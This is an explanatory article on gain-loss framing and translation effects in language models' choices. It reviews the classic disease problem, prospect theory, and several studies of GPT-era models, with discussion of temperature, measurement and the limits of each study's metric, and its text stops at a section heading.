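# How gain and loss wording, and translation between Chinese and English, change the choices of language models

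## What a framing effect is and how one is measured in a language model

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently between the same options because the wording has changed. Psychologists have studied it in people since the early 1980s, and researchers now look for it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because many people ask these programs for advice about money, health and work. Most of this research goes back to a question that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman put to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981).

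The students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read the problem in a gain frame. The safe option would save 200 people for certain, and the risky option had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read it in a loss frame. Under the safe option 400 people would die, and under the risky option there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

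In the gain frame, 72% chose the safe option. In the loss frame, only 22% did, and the other 78% chose the gamble. Yet the two versions describe the same programmes, since saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die. The gamble also has the same average outcome as the safe option, with 1/3 × 600 = 200 people saved and 2/3 × 600 = 400 deaths.

Each majority's choice is defensible by itself, because a person may reasonably prefer a certain 200 survivors to a gamble, or the reverse. But if the wording made no difference, about the same share of each group would have picked the safe option. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They also showed both versions to the same people and discussed the inconsistency with them, as they recount in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). Many of these people wanted to keep both answers but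 also wanted the answers to be consistent.

### Description invariance

The students' answers violate description invariance, which *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) defines as the requirement that equivalent formulations of a choice problem lead to the same order of preference. In 1986, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that this principle is so basic that theories of choice usually assume it without stating it. They also described two ways to satisfy it. A decision maker could translate every description into one standard form before choosing, for instance by restating all death rates as survival rates, or could rank options by their expected value, which does not depend on the wording. A language model could in principle do either, but the options in the disease problem have equal expected values, so a model that ranked them this way would need another basis for choosing.

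Some psychologists dispute that the two versions are equivalent for a reader. "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, while the gamble states both of its outcomes. When experimenters reword the safe option to mention both the 200 survivors and the 400 deaths, the effect in people tends to disappear. A speaker's choice of words can also carry information. For example, someone who calls a glass half full may be hinting that they expected it to be emptier. These are decent reasons not to call the students irrational, but they are a weaker defence of a model that gives advice, because the person asking has often copied the wording from a leaflet or a website without intending to hint at anything.

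### Prospect theory, reflection and loss aversion

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) gave the explanation of framing effects that most later work starts from. In this account, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and a value function v gives the subjective worth of each gain or loss. The function is concave for gains, so each further unit adds less than the one before. For example, the step from $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120. The function is convex for losses, so each further unit hurts less than the one before, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. A gamble that yields x with probability p and y with probability q is worth w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y), where w turns each probability into a "decision weight" that can be larger or smaller than the probability.

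A simplified version shows how this reverses the choice. Suppose a gain is worth its square root, a loss is worth minus the square root of its size, and probabilities are taken at face value.

- In the gain frame, 200 lives saved are worth √200 ≈ 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth √600 / 3 ≈ 8.2. The safe option wins.
- In the loss frame, 400 deaths are worth −√400 = −20, and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is worth −√600 × 2/3 ≈ −16.3. The gamble is less bad.

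The facts have not changed. Only the reference point has moved, from "everyone dies" to "nobody dies".

The curvature of the value function causes that reversal, not loss aversion, which is the tendency of losses to weigh more than equal gains. Doubling the weight of every loss turns −20 and −16.3 into −40 and −32.7, so the gamble is still the better option. Loss aversion affects choices when a single gamble mixes gains and losses, as when people refuse a fair bet on a coin toss.

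Reflection is a different thing again. It is the tendency to avoid risk among gains and seek it among losses, and it also appears when the outcomes themselves have opposite signs. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices. Offered a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, 84% took the sure gain. Offered a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000, 87% took the gamble. Winning $240 and losing $750 are not two descriptions of one event, so the switch from caution to gambling does not by itself violate description invariance. (The combination was still a poor one: taken together, the two popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while the two unpopular ones give the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750.)

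A pair of problems from Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper is a borderline case. Some respondents imagined being $300 richer and then chose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing; 72% took the sure gain. Others imagined being $500 richer and then chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing; 36% took the sure loss. Although one group chose between gains and the other between losses, both faced the same final outcomes, $400 for certain or an even chance of $300 or $500, so the difference in their choices counts against invariance.

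A test for a framing effect in a language model has to keep the outcomes fixed while the wording changes, so a model's preference for gambles among losses, or its refusal to bet on a coin, is not enough to show one. Caution over gains and gambling over losses also need not appear in every problem. In the 1992 paper, Tversky and Kahneman report that people show the opposite pattern when the probabilities are low, which is roughly why the same person may buy both a lottery ticket and insurance.

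### Two kinds of gain and loss wording

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, which offers a safe option and a gamble and frames the outcomes of both. Attribute framing is simpler and describes one feature of one thing positively or negatively, such as by calling beef 80% lean or 20% fat. Prospect theory's account of certain and risky outcomes hardly applies to attribute framing, and psychologists more often suppose that a favourable label just brings favourable associations to mind.

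The wording of medical statistics can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people compared surgery with radiation therapy for lung cancer. When the figures were given as survival rates, 18% favoured radiation, compared with 44% when the same figures were given as death rates. Surgery carried a 10% risk of death during or soon after the operation, and radiation carried no such risk. A fall in deaths from 10% to 0% evidently impressed people more than a rise in survival from 90% to 100%. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to the wording than patients.

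Experiments on language models use both kinds. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, give models versions of the disease problem with 600 people, thousands of dollars, pieces of equipment or hectares at stake. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, come closer to attribute framing. They describe one action, such as a treatment or an investment, as having an "80% chance of success" or a "20% chance of not succeeding", and the model must recommend it, recommend against it or answer "uncertain". This second design has no safe option to compare with the action, so a result from one design may not hold in the other.

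### Why one answer is not enough

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model must answer A or B and gives A a probability of 70%. It answers A in 70% of runs at temperature 1 and in about 84% at 0.5, and it should always answer A at 0.

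In practice, even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes this to hardware factors, such as the parallel calculations of graphics processors, and notes that GPT-5 does not let the user set the temperature. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for a small Llama model. Much of that variation may be in phrasing rather than in the choice made. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that this kind of noise has little effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but a large effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. When a problem's two options have equal expected value, the probability of the token that states the choice could easily fall in that middle range.

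If a model picks the safe option 70% of the time whatever the wording, it has no framing effect. But if an experimenter runs it once under each frame at temperature 1, the two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. More runs reduce this sampling error, but slowly. The standard error of the difference between the frames is about 12 percentage points with 30 runs per frame and about 6 with 120.

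Chandramouli and Gernand ran each version of each scenario 30 times at temperature 1.0, which gives 120 runs per frame across their four topics. Every run was a new conversation, so no earlier answer could affect a later one. They also randomized whether the safe option appeared as A or B, in case a model tends to choose one letter regardless of the option it labels.

Temperature also affects what a result means. If a loss frame lowers the probability of the safe answer from 95% to 55%, an experiment at temperature 1 will show a difference of 40 points, but one at temperature 0 will show no difference, because the safe answer is still more likely. If the probability falls from 52% to 48%, the difference is only 4 points at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 the model switches from always choosing the safe answer to never choosing it. Zhang and colleagues used temperature 0, so their percentages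 can't be directly compared with those of Chandramouli and Gernand.

### The measures

The wording gap is the share of safe choices under the gain frame minus the share under the loss frame, in percentage points. For the students in the 1981 study, it was 72 − 22 = 50 points. A gap of zero means the wording had no average effect, and a negative gap means the loss frame produced more safe choices.

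Chandramouli and Gernand call a model "swayed" if its gap is at least 10 points in either direction and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. They place a model within the threshold only if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10. The 10-point threshold is a convention, and a gap of 6 points may still be real. In their original set, the outbreak and the reserve fund were always worded as gains and the storm and the wildfire always as losses, so a gap could have come from the topics rather than the wording. They therefore wrote a mirrored version of every scenario, with the same facts in the opposite frame.

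A measure for advice must allow more than two answers. Zhang and colleagues compare the recommendation under the gain frame, y^G, with the one under the loss frame, y^L, where each can be "yes", "no" or "uncertain". A category change is any case in which y^G ≠ y^L. A direct reversal is a category change in which one recommendation is "yes" and the other is "no". Both measures count changes in either direction, so opposite changes cannot cancel out as they can in the wording gap. However, random variation can only increase the measures.

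A model can answer the same prompt differently each time it runs, so measuring a framing effect requires a baseline for how often this happens, called the same-prompt disagreement. In one part of their study, Zhang and colleagues ran every prompt three times on three models. Answers to the same prompt disagreed in 7.12% of comparisons, and answers to the two frames disagreed in 34.32%. The wording therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the disagreement between frames.

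For translated questions two more measures are useful. The translation change rate is the share of questions on which a model picks a different option after translation. The net shift is the change in the overall distribution of its choices. One way to put a number on the net shift is to ask what share of answers must have changed, at the very least, to get from the old totals to the new ones. It can never exceed the translation change rate and may be far smaller. An invented example with ten questions shows how far apart the two can be:

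| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Safe in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | risky | risky | risky | risky | 6 |
| English | safe | safe | safe | safe | risky | risky | safe | safe | risky | risky | 6 |

The model changed its answers to questions 5, 6, 7 and 8 between languages, so its translation change rate is 40%. The net shift is zero because two answers moved in each direction. The totals are therefore the same in both languages, even though someone who asked question 5 would get different advice in each.

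But the changes in the table may be random rather than caused by translation. The model that leans 70 to 30 on every question would change about four answers in ten between two runs in the same language. Random draws would produce balanced changes, but so would translation if it pushed some answers towards caution and others towards risk. Only repeated runs in each language can separate the two explanations.

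### Translation as a change of description

Description invariance applies to any two equivalent descriptions, even if they are in different languages. A faithful translation keeps the amounts, probabilities and options the same, so the choice should stay the same too. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Rational Investors?*, treat translation from Chinese to English as a test for the framing effect. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) uses the term "linguistic framing" when it compares prompts in the two languages.

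Translation, though, is a much less controlled change than gain and loss wording. The latter alters only a phrase or two of the prompt, and prospect theory predicts more gambling under the loss frame. Translation replaces every word, and there is no such general prediction for its effect. If the answer changes, the cause could be a translation error, weaker ability in one language, or different attitudes in the Chinese and English texts the model learned from. The prompt language may also suggest where the user lives, and so which laws, prices or customs good advice should take into account. A different answer is therefore not always a mistake, whereas it is hard to think of a similar reason to treat an 80% chance of success differently from a 20% chance of failure.

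Experimenters can also write each problem in both frames and both languages, which makes four prompts. They can then test whether the gap in choices between the gain and loss frames is larger in one language than in the other. Psychologists first studied this question in people making decisions in a foreign language.

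## Rescue problems in both wordings, from GPT-3 to six later models

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) gave the disease problem to GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. One version used the gain frame ("Exactly 200 people will be saved") and the other used the loss frame ("Exactly 400 people will die"). GPT-3 continued texts rather than answering users, so each prompt ended with "Answer: Option" and the model supplied the letter.

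They also varied the numbers, using eight population sizes from 60 to 6,000 and eleven chances of success from 1/6 to 5/6. The safe option always saved as many people as the gamble did on average. Each combination appeared in both frames and in four layouts, with the gamble as option A or B and in first or second place. That makes 8 × 11 × 2 × 4 = 704 prompts.

| Gamble's chance of saving everyone | Chose the gamble, gain frame | Chose the gamble, loss frame | Wording gap |
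|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 11.3% | 60.0% | 48.7 |
| Exactly 1/2 | 21.9% | 46.9% | 25.0 |
| Above 1/2 | 84.4% | 93.8% | 9.4 |
| All prompts | 45.4% | 74.1% | 28.7 |
| Students in 1981 (chance of 1/3) | 28% | 78% | 50 |

GPT-3's wording gap was almost the same as the students' when the gamble would probably fail, as in the original problem. When the gamble would probably succeed, GPT-3 usually took it whatever the wording. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that people might do this too, since a gamble with an 80% chance of saving everyone is not very risky.

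Prospect theory gives a reason to doubt that. If the value of a gain is its square root, saving a share p of the population for certain is worth √p times as much as saving everyone, while a gamble that saves everyone with probability p is worth only p times as much. √p is larger than p for every probability between 0 and 1, so the theory predicts the safe choice in the gain frame at 5/6 as well as at 1/3. GPT-3 may have followed a cruder rule, such as taking the gamble whenever it is likely to succeed. If so, its resemblance to the students at low probabilities is partly a coincidence.

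*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) also found that GPT-3's preferences differed between gains and losses. It used pairs of gambles from the prospect-theory experiments rather than a rescue story, so part of this difference may be the reflection effect.

### A famous problem in the training data

GPT-3 was trained on hundreds of billions of words of internet text and books. The disease problem appears in many textbooks and articles, often with the students' answers next to it, so language models have very likely been trained on it. This could bias an experiment in either direction. A model might repeat the majority answers from its training data, or it might have learned from textbooks that the two answers should agree, and so give consistent answers only to this problem.

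Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 could fail a famous problem after a small change to it. In the problem, a person must choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, and most people choose wrongly. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7 when the cards appeared in the order A, K, 4, 7, but chose A and K when the order was 4, 7, A, K. A model that had worked out the rule would have chosen the same cards both times. This doesn't prove that GPT-3 remembered the first answer, but it is a good reason to test framing on problems that look less like the original.

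The new numbers in Jones and Steinhardt's prompts make the problem a little harder to recognise, but a story about 600 people and a deadly disease is still easy to recognise. Chandramouli and Gernand changed the story more in their November 2026 experiment. Only one of their four scenarios is an outbreak, and the others concern a reserve fund, municipal equipment in a storm and a forest in a wildfire. However, all four keep the numbers of the 1981 problem, so a model could still recognise it, and Chandramouli and Gernand could not check whether any model had seen their scenarios.

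In the outbreak and the storm, the gamble has a one-in-three chance of success. In the other two scenarios, the chance is unknown but "plausibly between 10% and 50%". At the midpoint of that range, the gamble keeps 180 units on average and the safe option keeps 200. Neither option is clearly correct in any scenario, so a model's choices count against it only if they differ between the frames.

### Six models without further information

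The six models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Qwen3 235B from Alibaba and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta. None is especially new (the OpenAI versions date from July 2024 to April 2025). All six answered directly, because Chandramouli and Gernand switched off Gemini's thinking step and included no reasoning models. Other researchers have found reasoning models much less sensitive to the wording.

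Chandramouli and Gernand ran each of the six models 1,920 times and discarded one faulty run, which left 11,519 choices to analyse. In a quarter of these runs, the prompt contained only the scenario and its two options. In those runs, all six models chose the safe option far less often under the loss frame than under the gain frame. The gap was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 27 percentage points, and largest for Llama 4 Maverick, at 79. Llama 4 Maverick chose the safe option in 84% of runs under the gain frame and 5% under the loss frame. With 120 runs per frame, these gaps are too large to be random variation.

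It seems unlikely that the models were only repeating the answers to the disease problem. In the original set of scenarios, the loss frame appears only with the storm and the wildfire, where nobody dies, yet every model had a gap of at least 23 points on that set alone.

### What happened when the models could read more

In the remaining runs, a model could read more about the two options before choosing. It first saw the scenario and the names of seven information cards: cost, benefits, timing, reliability, worst case, side effects and who is affected. It picked cards up to a limit of two, three or four, read them, then answered A or B. The cards for a scenario were the same in both frames. The models nearly always opened as many cards as the limit allowed.

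The table gives the percentage of safe choices under the gain frame and the loss frame, with the wording gap in brackets. Chandramouli and Gernand computed the gaps before rounding, so some are a point off the difference between the percentages shown.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 / 38 (62) | 100 / 89 (11) | 100 / 94 (6) | 100 / 96 (4) |
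| GPT-4o | 100 / 59 (41) | 99 / 84 (15) | 100 / 91 (9) | 100 / 94 (6) |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 / 28 (69) | 98 / 97 (2) | 99 / 93 (7) | 100 / 90 (10) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 / 70 (27) | 98 / 81 (17) | 100 / 91 (9) | 98 / 92 (7) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 / 5 (79) | 99 / 55 (44) | 99 / 71 (28) | 99 / 68 (32) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 / 23 (60) | 96 / 60 (36) | 98 / 38 (59) | 100 / 34 (66) |

Nearly all the change came under the loss frame, because the models already took the safe option almost every time under the gain frame. GPT-4.1 improved most steadily, with its gap falling from 62 points to 4. GPT-4o and Gemini also improved at each step. Qwen3 had almost no gap with two cards, but it gambled more under the loss frame as the limit rose. GPT-4o-mini did the same to a much greater degree. Its gap fell to 36 points with two cards and then rose to 66, higher than with no cards.

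A gap of 10 points means that roughly one choice in ten depends on the wording. Chandramouli and Gernand set this threshold after a first round of 360 runs and before the other 11,160. Of the 18 results with cards, only GPT-4.1's with four cards and Qwen3's with two fell within it. GPT-4o's gap with four cards was 6 points, but it did not qualify because its 95% confidence interval, from 1.5 to 11.6, extends past 10. GPT-4.1's interval with four cards, from 0.3 to 9.4, narrowly qualified. Because that interval excludes zero, even this small gap is probably real. No model would have met a threshold of 5 points at any card limit.

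### Why the mirrored scenarios matter

On the original four scenarios, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had gaps of only 0 to 2 points whenever they could read cards. Their gaps were larger on the mirrored scenarios, which state the same facts in the opposite frame. GPT-4.1's gap there was 22 points with two cards, 12 with three and 7 with four, and GPT-4o's was 29, 17 and 10. A researcher who tested only the original scenarios might have concluded that a little extra information removes the framing effect.

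Almost all of this came from the outbreak scenario in the loss frame, where the safe option reads "400 people will die for certain". With cards, GPT-4.1 chose that option in 66 of 90 runs and GPT-4o in 59 of 90, while both chose the safe option at least 96% of the time in each of the other seven scenarios. Without the outbreak scenario, neither model's gap would have been more than 3 points.

This is also the scenario closest to the textbook problem, so the two models may have been following a pattern from their training data. The mention of deaths may also have mattered, since lost equipment and lost forest did not have the same effect. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The other models had trouble with different scenarios. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, did worst on the reserve fund, where it accepted a certain loss of $400,000 in only 19 of 90 runs.

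The gap also depended on the exact wording of the scenario. Chandramouli and Gernand had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, write two paraphrases of each original scenario with the same numbers, options and frame. Without cards, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points across the three versions, depending on the model. With cards, it varied by 12 points or less for four models, but by 35 to 48 points for GPT-4o-mini. Testing GPT-4o-mini with only one wording of one story could therefore make it look much more or less sensitive to framing than it usually is.

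### Did the cards reduce framing, or just favour the safe option?

The falling gaps in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the cards give reasons against the gamble. In the outbreak, for example, the safe programme has mild, well-documented side effects and works immediately, while the gamble has unknown side effects and a delay of about two weeks. In the wildfire, the worst-case card describes the loss of all 600 hectares as "likely". Only the benefits card contains a point in the gamble's favour. When the models could open three or four cards, they chose the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs.

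A model given such cards has a good reason to choose the safe option under either frame. It already did so nearly every time under the gain frame, so the cards could raise the share of safe choices only under the loss frame, and the gap between the frames had to shrink. This would happen even if the model remained just as sensitive to the wording.

Gemini's smaller gap with four cards may reflect a higher starting share of safe choices rather than any gain in consistency. Chandramouli and Gernand estimated that the loss frame cut Gemini's odds of a safe choice, meaning the number of safe choices for each risky one, by a factor of about eight both with no cards and with four. Dividing the odds by eight lowers a safe share of 90% to about 53%, but a share of 99% only to about 93%. The smaller gap is still an improvement for users, because fewer answers depend on the wording, but it might widen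 again if the extra information favoured the gamble.

Another problem is that the prompt format changed. A model answered in a single turn when there were no cards, but otherwise had to pick cards first and answer in a second turn. This change alone could explain some of the drop between no cards and two. A version with the same two turns but no useful information on the cards would have shown how much.

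The format stays the same between two and four cards. Over that range, the gap fell by a further 7 to 13 points in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and 30 in GPT-4o-mini. Letting a model read more therefore sometimes goes with a smaller framing effect and sometimes with a larger one, even when most of what it can read points the same way.

### The comparison with students

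In October 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students at Penn State, who could open up to four cards, one at a time. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of gain-frame decisions and 49% of loss-frame decisions, a gap of 19 points before rounding. The gap was −4 points with two or three cards and 6 points with four, and the intervals for these two gaps both include zero.

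This doesn't show that information reduces framing in people too, because the students never saw the mirrored versions and always answered the two gain-frame scenarios before the two loss-frame ones. A difference between the frames could therefore come from the topic or the order.

The students also seem to have lost patience. They opened all four cards in 54% of the gain-frame decisions but only 34% of the loss-frame decisions that followed. So the decisions made after opening few cards include many late ones about storms and wildfires, and perhaps many made by tired students. The statistical evidence that the gap differed between those who read little and those who read more is also weak, with a p-value of 0.03 under one method and 0.06 under another. For the same reasons, the students' gap of 19 points is a poor benchmark for the models' gaps of 27 to 79 points.

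### Does "200 people will be saved" mean exactly 200?

*Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) uses the term "proof by arithmetic" for the usual argument that the two frames are equivalent. The subtraction (600 − 200 = 400) works only if a reader takes both numbers as exact. In ordinary speech, a number often means "at least" that many. For example, someone who says they have $20 to lend may well have more.

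On that reading, the students' choices make sense. Saving at least 200 people is better than a gamble that saves 200 on average, so the safe option wins in the gain frame. A plan under which at least 400 people die is worse than a gamble in which 400 die on average, so the gamble wins in the loss frame. The two safe options describe different outcomes, so a person who treats them differently has not violated description invariance.

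Mandel asked people how they had read the numbers in a similar problem, and 64% said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and the rest said "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read "at least". When Mandel's options accounted for all 600 people, most people read the numbers as exact, and the frame made no difference.

Other researchers have challenged this. In another of Mandel's experiments, with about 38 people per group, adding the word "exactly" reduced the gap from 32 points to 16, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group in *Exactly* (2013) and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. A colleague of theirs runs a yearly classroom version that includes "exactly". Among 250 students, 63% chose the safe option in the gain frame and 25% in the loss frame. *High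 in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025) also cites earlier experiments in which people who understood the two versions as equivalent still showed the effect.

The best recent evidence supports a compromise. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested 1,697 American adults on problems about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wording, 24% chose the gamble in the gain frame and 48% in the loss frame. When both options stated all their outcomes, the figures were 25% and 35%. Incomplete descriptions seem to account for more than half of the effect in people, but a gap of about 10 points remains. Many earlier experiments found no gap with complete descriptions, but most were small.

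Jones and Steinhardt put "exactly" into both of their versions, and GPT-3 still had a gap of 49 points when the gamble was likely to fail. This counts against applying Mandel's objection to the models, but the word's effect on GPT-3 is unknown because Jones and Steinhardt ran no version without it.

Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios are more exposed to this problem. Their safe options say that 200 people "are saved for certain" or that 400 units "are lost for certain", and "for certain" excludes chance but not a higher number. Two of their paraphrases say "exactly", one about an outbreak in the gain frame and one about a storm in the loss frame, but neither has a counterpart in the opposite frame. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that the two outbreak versions may not read as exact complements.

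The information cards allow an indirect test of whether models gambled under the loss frame because they read "400 will die" as "at least 400". Under that frame, the benefits card supplies the missing half of the description, for instance that the safe programme "guarantees 200 people saved". If that reading caused the gambling, models that opened this card more often should have gambled less. GPT-4.1 fits this prediction well. It opened the benefits card in 12% of runs with a limit of two cards, 46% with three and 82% with four, while its gap fell from 11 points to 6 and then 4. GPT-4o shows the same pattern.

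GPT-4o-mini's gap instead rose from 36 points to 59 and then 66 as it opened the benefits card in 41%, 74% and 86% of runs. Qwen3's gap also rose as it opened the card more often. These are only associations, because a higher limit also let the models read other cards, but GPT-4o-mini's results are hard to explain by a misreading of "400". A direct test would give a model DeKay's complete descriptions in both frames, with no cards. Neither Jones and Steinhardt nor Chandramouli and Gernand ran this test.

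## Lotteries given to twenty conversational and reasoning models

The six models in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment all answered directly. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared conversational models of this kind with reasoning models, whose developers train them to work through a problem at length before answering. They gave 20 models plain lotteries with no story attached, and put the same lotteries to 360 people in the United States. There were three pairs:

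| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair of lotteries appeared in one version with amounts to win and in another with amounts to lose. Some questions stated the odds, while others showed a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes for each option. The prompt asked for the letter of the chosen option alone, with one sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. The options were also shown in both orders, which made 324 questions per model. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 1.

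Seven of the twenty models were widely used ones, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other 13 were open models. Six of these were intermediate versions of a single family, Olmo 3, saved at different stages of training, so the sample is less varied than twenty unrelated models would be.

### Two groups of models

For every question, Ge and colleagues computed how often each model chose a given option. They then correlated these shares with those of other models, the human participants, and an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the higher average payoff. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of shares rise and fall together perfectly.

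The three best-known reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the payoff maximizer. The conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 all had correlations below 0.5. Correlations were usually above 0.8 between two models from the same group and typically 0.6 or less between two from different groups. The order of the options strongly affected the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models.

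Neither group was much like the human participants. The closest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with them. The participants' correlation with the payoff maximizer was 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues picked lotteries on which people tend to choose differently from it.

The split between the groups is too large to be random variation between runs, but it comes from only three pairs of lotteries. In the first pair, the average payoffs differ by about 1%, so a model has to do the arithmetic to agree with the payoff maximizer and would lose very little by disagreeing. A low correlation therefore shows that a model did not calculate the averages or did not act on them, but it does not show that the model chose badly.

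When the question listed past outcomes instead of stating the odds, all seven widely used models moved away from the payoff maximizer. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little, while the conversational models and most of the open reasoning models moved a long way. People moved closer to the payoff maximizer.

### What the frame-consistency score measures

Ge and colleagues report that gain and loss framing strongly affected the conversational models but not the reasoning models. To their surprise, it also affected people less than it affected the conversational models. These findings rest on a score they call frame consistency:

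frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p(gain) is how often the model chooses an option when the amounts are winnings, and p(loss) is how often it chooses the same option when they are losses. Suppose a model takes the gamble in pair 2 in 90% of runs when 5,000 is a prize and 40% when it is a loss. The difference is |0.9 − (1 − 0.4)| = 0.3, so the model scores 0.7 on this pair.

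To get a perfect score, a model has to reverse its preference exactly when winnings become losses. The appendix shows that the gain and loss versions are different lotteries rather than two descriptions of the same one. The loss version puts the word "Lose" in front of each amount, so winning 3,500 for certain becomes losing 3,500 for certain. The study therefore tests reflection more than description invariance.

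Four imaginary agents show what the score rewards in pair 2:

| Agent | Takes the gamble to win | Takes the gamble to lose | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the average payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Takes a sure gain but gambles over losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the certain option | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The last agent is consistently risk-averse, yet it gets the worst possible score. The second agent shows the human pattern that prospect theory describes and gets a perfect score.

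This probably explains the surprising result for people. Ge and colleagues treated the participants as one group, and any group that splits fairly evenly on both versions will score well, even if many of its members are inconsistent. So the result is not evidence that people resist gain and loss wording better than conversational models do.

To turn pair 2 into a framing test, an experimenter could give a person 5,000 and then offer a choice between losing 1,500 for certain and a 20% chance of losing all 5,000. The person would then be choosing between keeping 3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of keeping 5,000, the same final amounts and odds as in the winning version of pair 2. Ge and colleagues did not include this version.

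### Reading the fitted risk attitudes

Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices. In it, a gain of x is worth x^σ and a loss of the same size is worth −x^σ, while γ controls how far the weight given to a probability departs from the probability itself. If u(A) and u(B) are the resulting values of the two options, the chance of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

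The parameter β measures decisiveness. Near zero, the choice is a coin toss, and at high values the agent almost always takes the option with the higher value. Gains and losses each have their own β, and a risk-neutral agent who takes probabilities at face value has σ = γ = 1. For questions that stated the odds, the estimates were:

| | σ | γ | β for gains | β for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 |
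| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 |

GPT-5.1 and the human group have nearly the same σ and γ and differ mainly in decisiveness. GPT-5.1 almost always took the option that the formula favours. The human group did so less reliably for gains, and its choices for losses look random, with a decisiveness of 0.01, the lowest value that the fitting procedure allowed.

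GPT-4.1's choices between losses also look random, but its individual answers may not have been. A model that always picked the first option would choose each option half the time once both orders were averaged. The formula ignores order, so it would not distinguish this habit from random choice.

Ge and colleagues warn that their data may not identify the parameters and recommend using them only for broad comparisons. The usual form of prospect theory multiplies the value of every loss by a loss-aversion factor λ. In a choice between two losses, only the product of λ and β affects the prediction, so no amount of such data can separate them. Ge and colleagues therefore used two values of β instead of λ. This also changed the other parameters greatly. The human σ was 0.04 when they fitted the usual form, which implies extreme risk aversion, but is 0.87 in the table.

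The estimates for GPT-5.1 are no more reliable. Its reported 95% confidence interval for σ, 1.28 to 1.35, excludes the estimate of 0.87. This is probably because GPT-5.1 answered so consistently that its choices show little more than which option it prefers in each pair. A σ of 0.87 with a γ of 0.81, a σ of 1.3 with a γ of 1.17, and perfect risk neutrality all predict the same preferences. The table is therefore not good evidence that GPT-5.1 is slightly risk-averse.

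### Asking for an explanation

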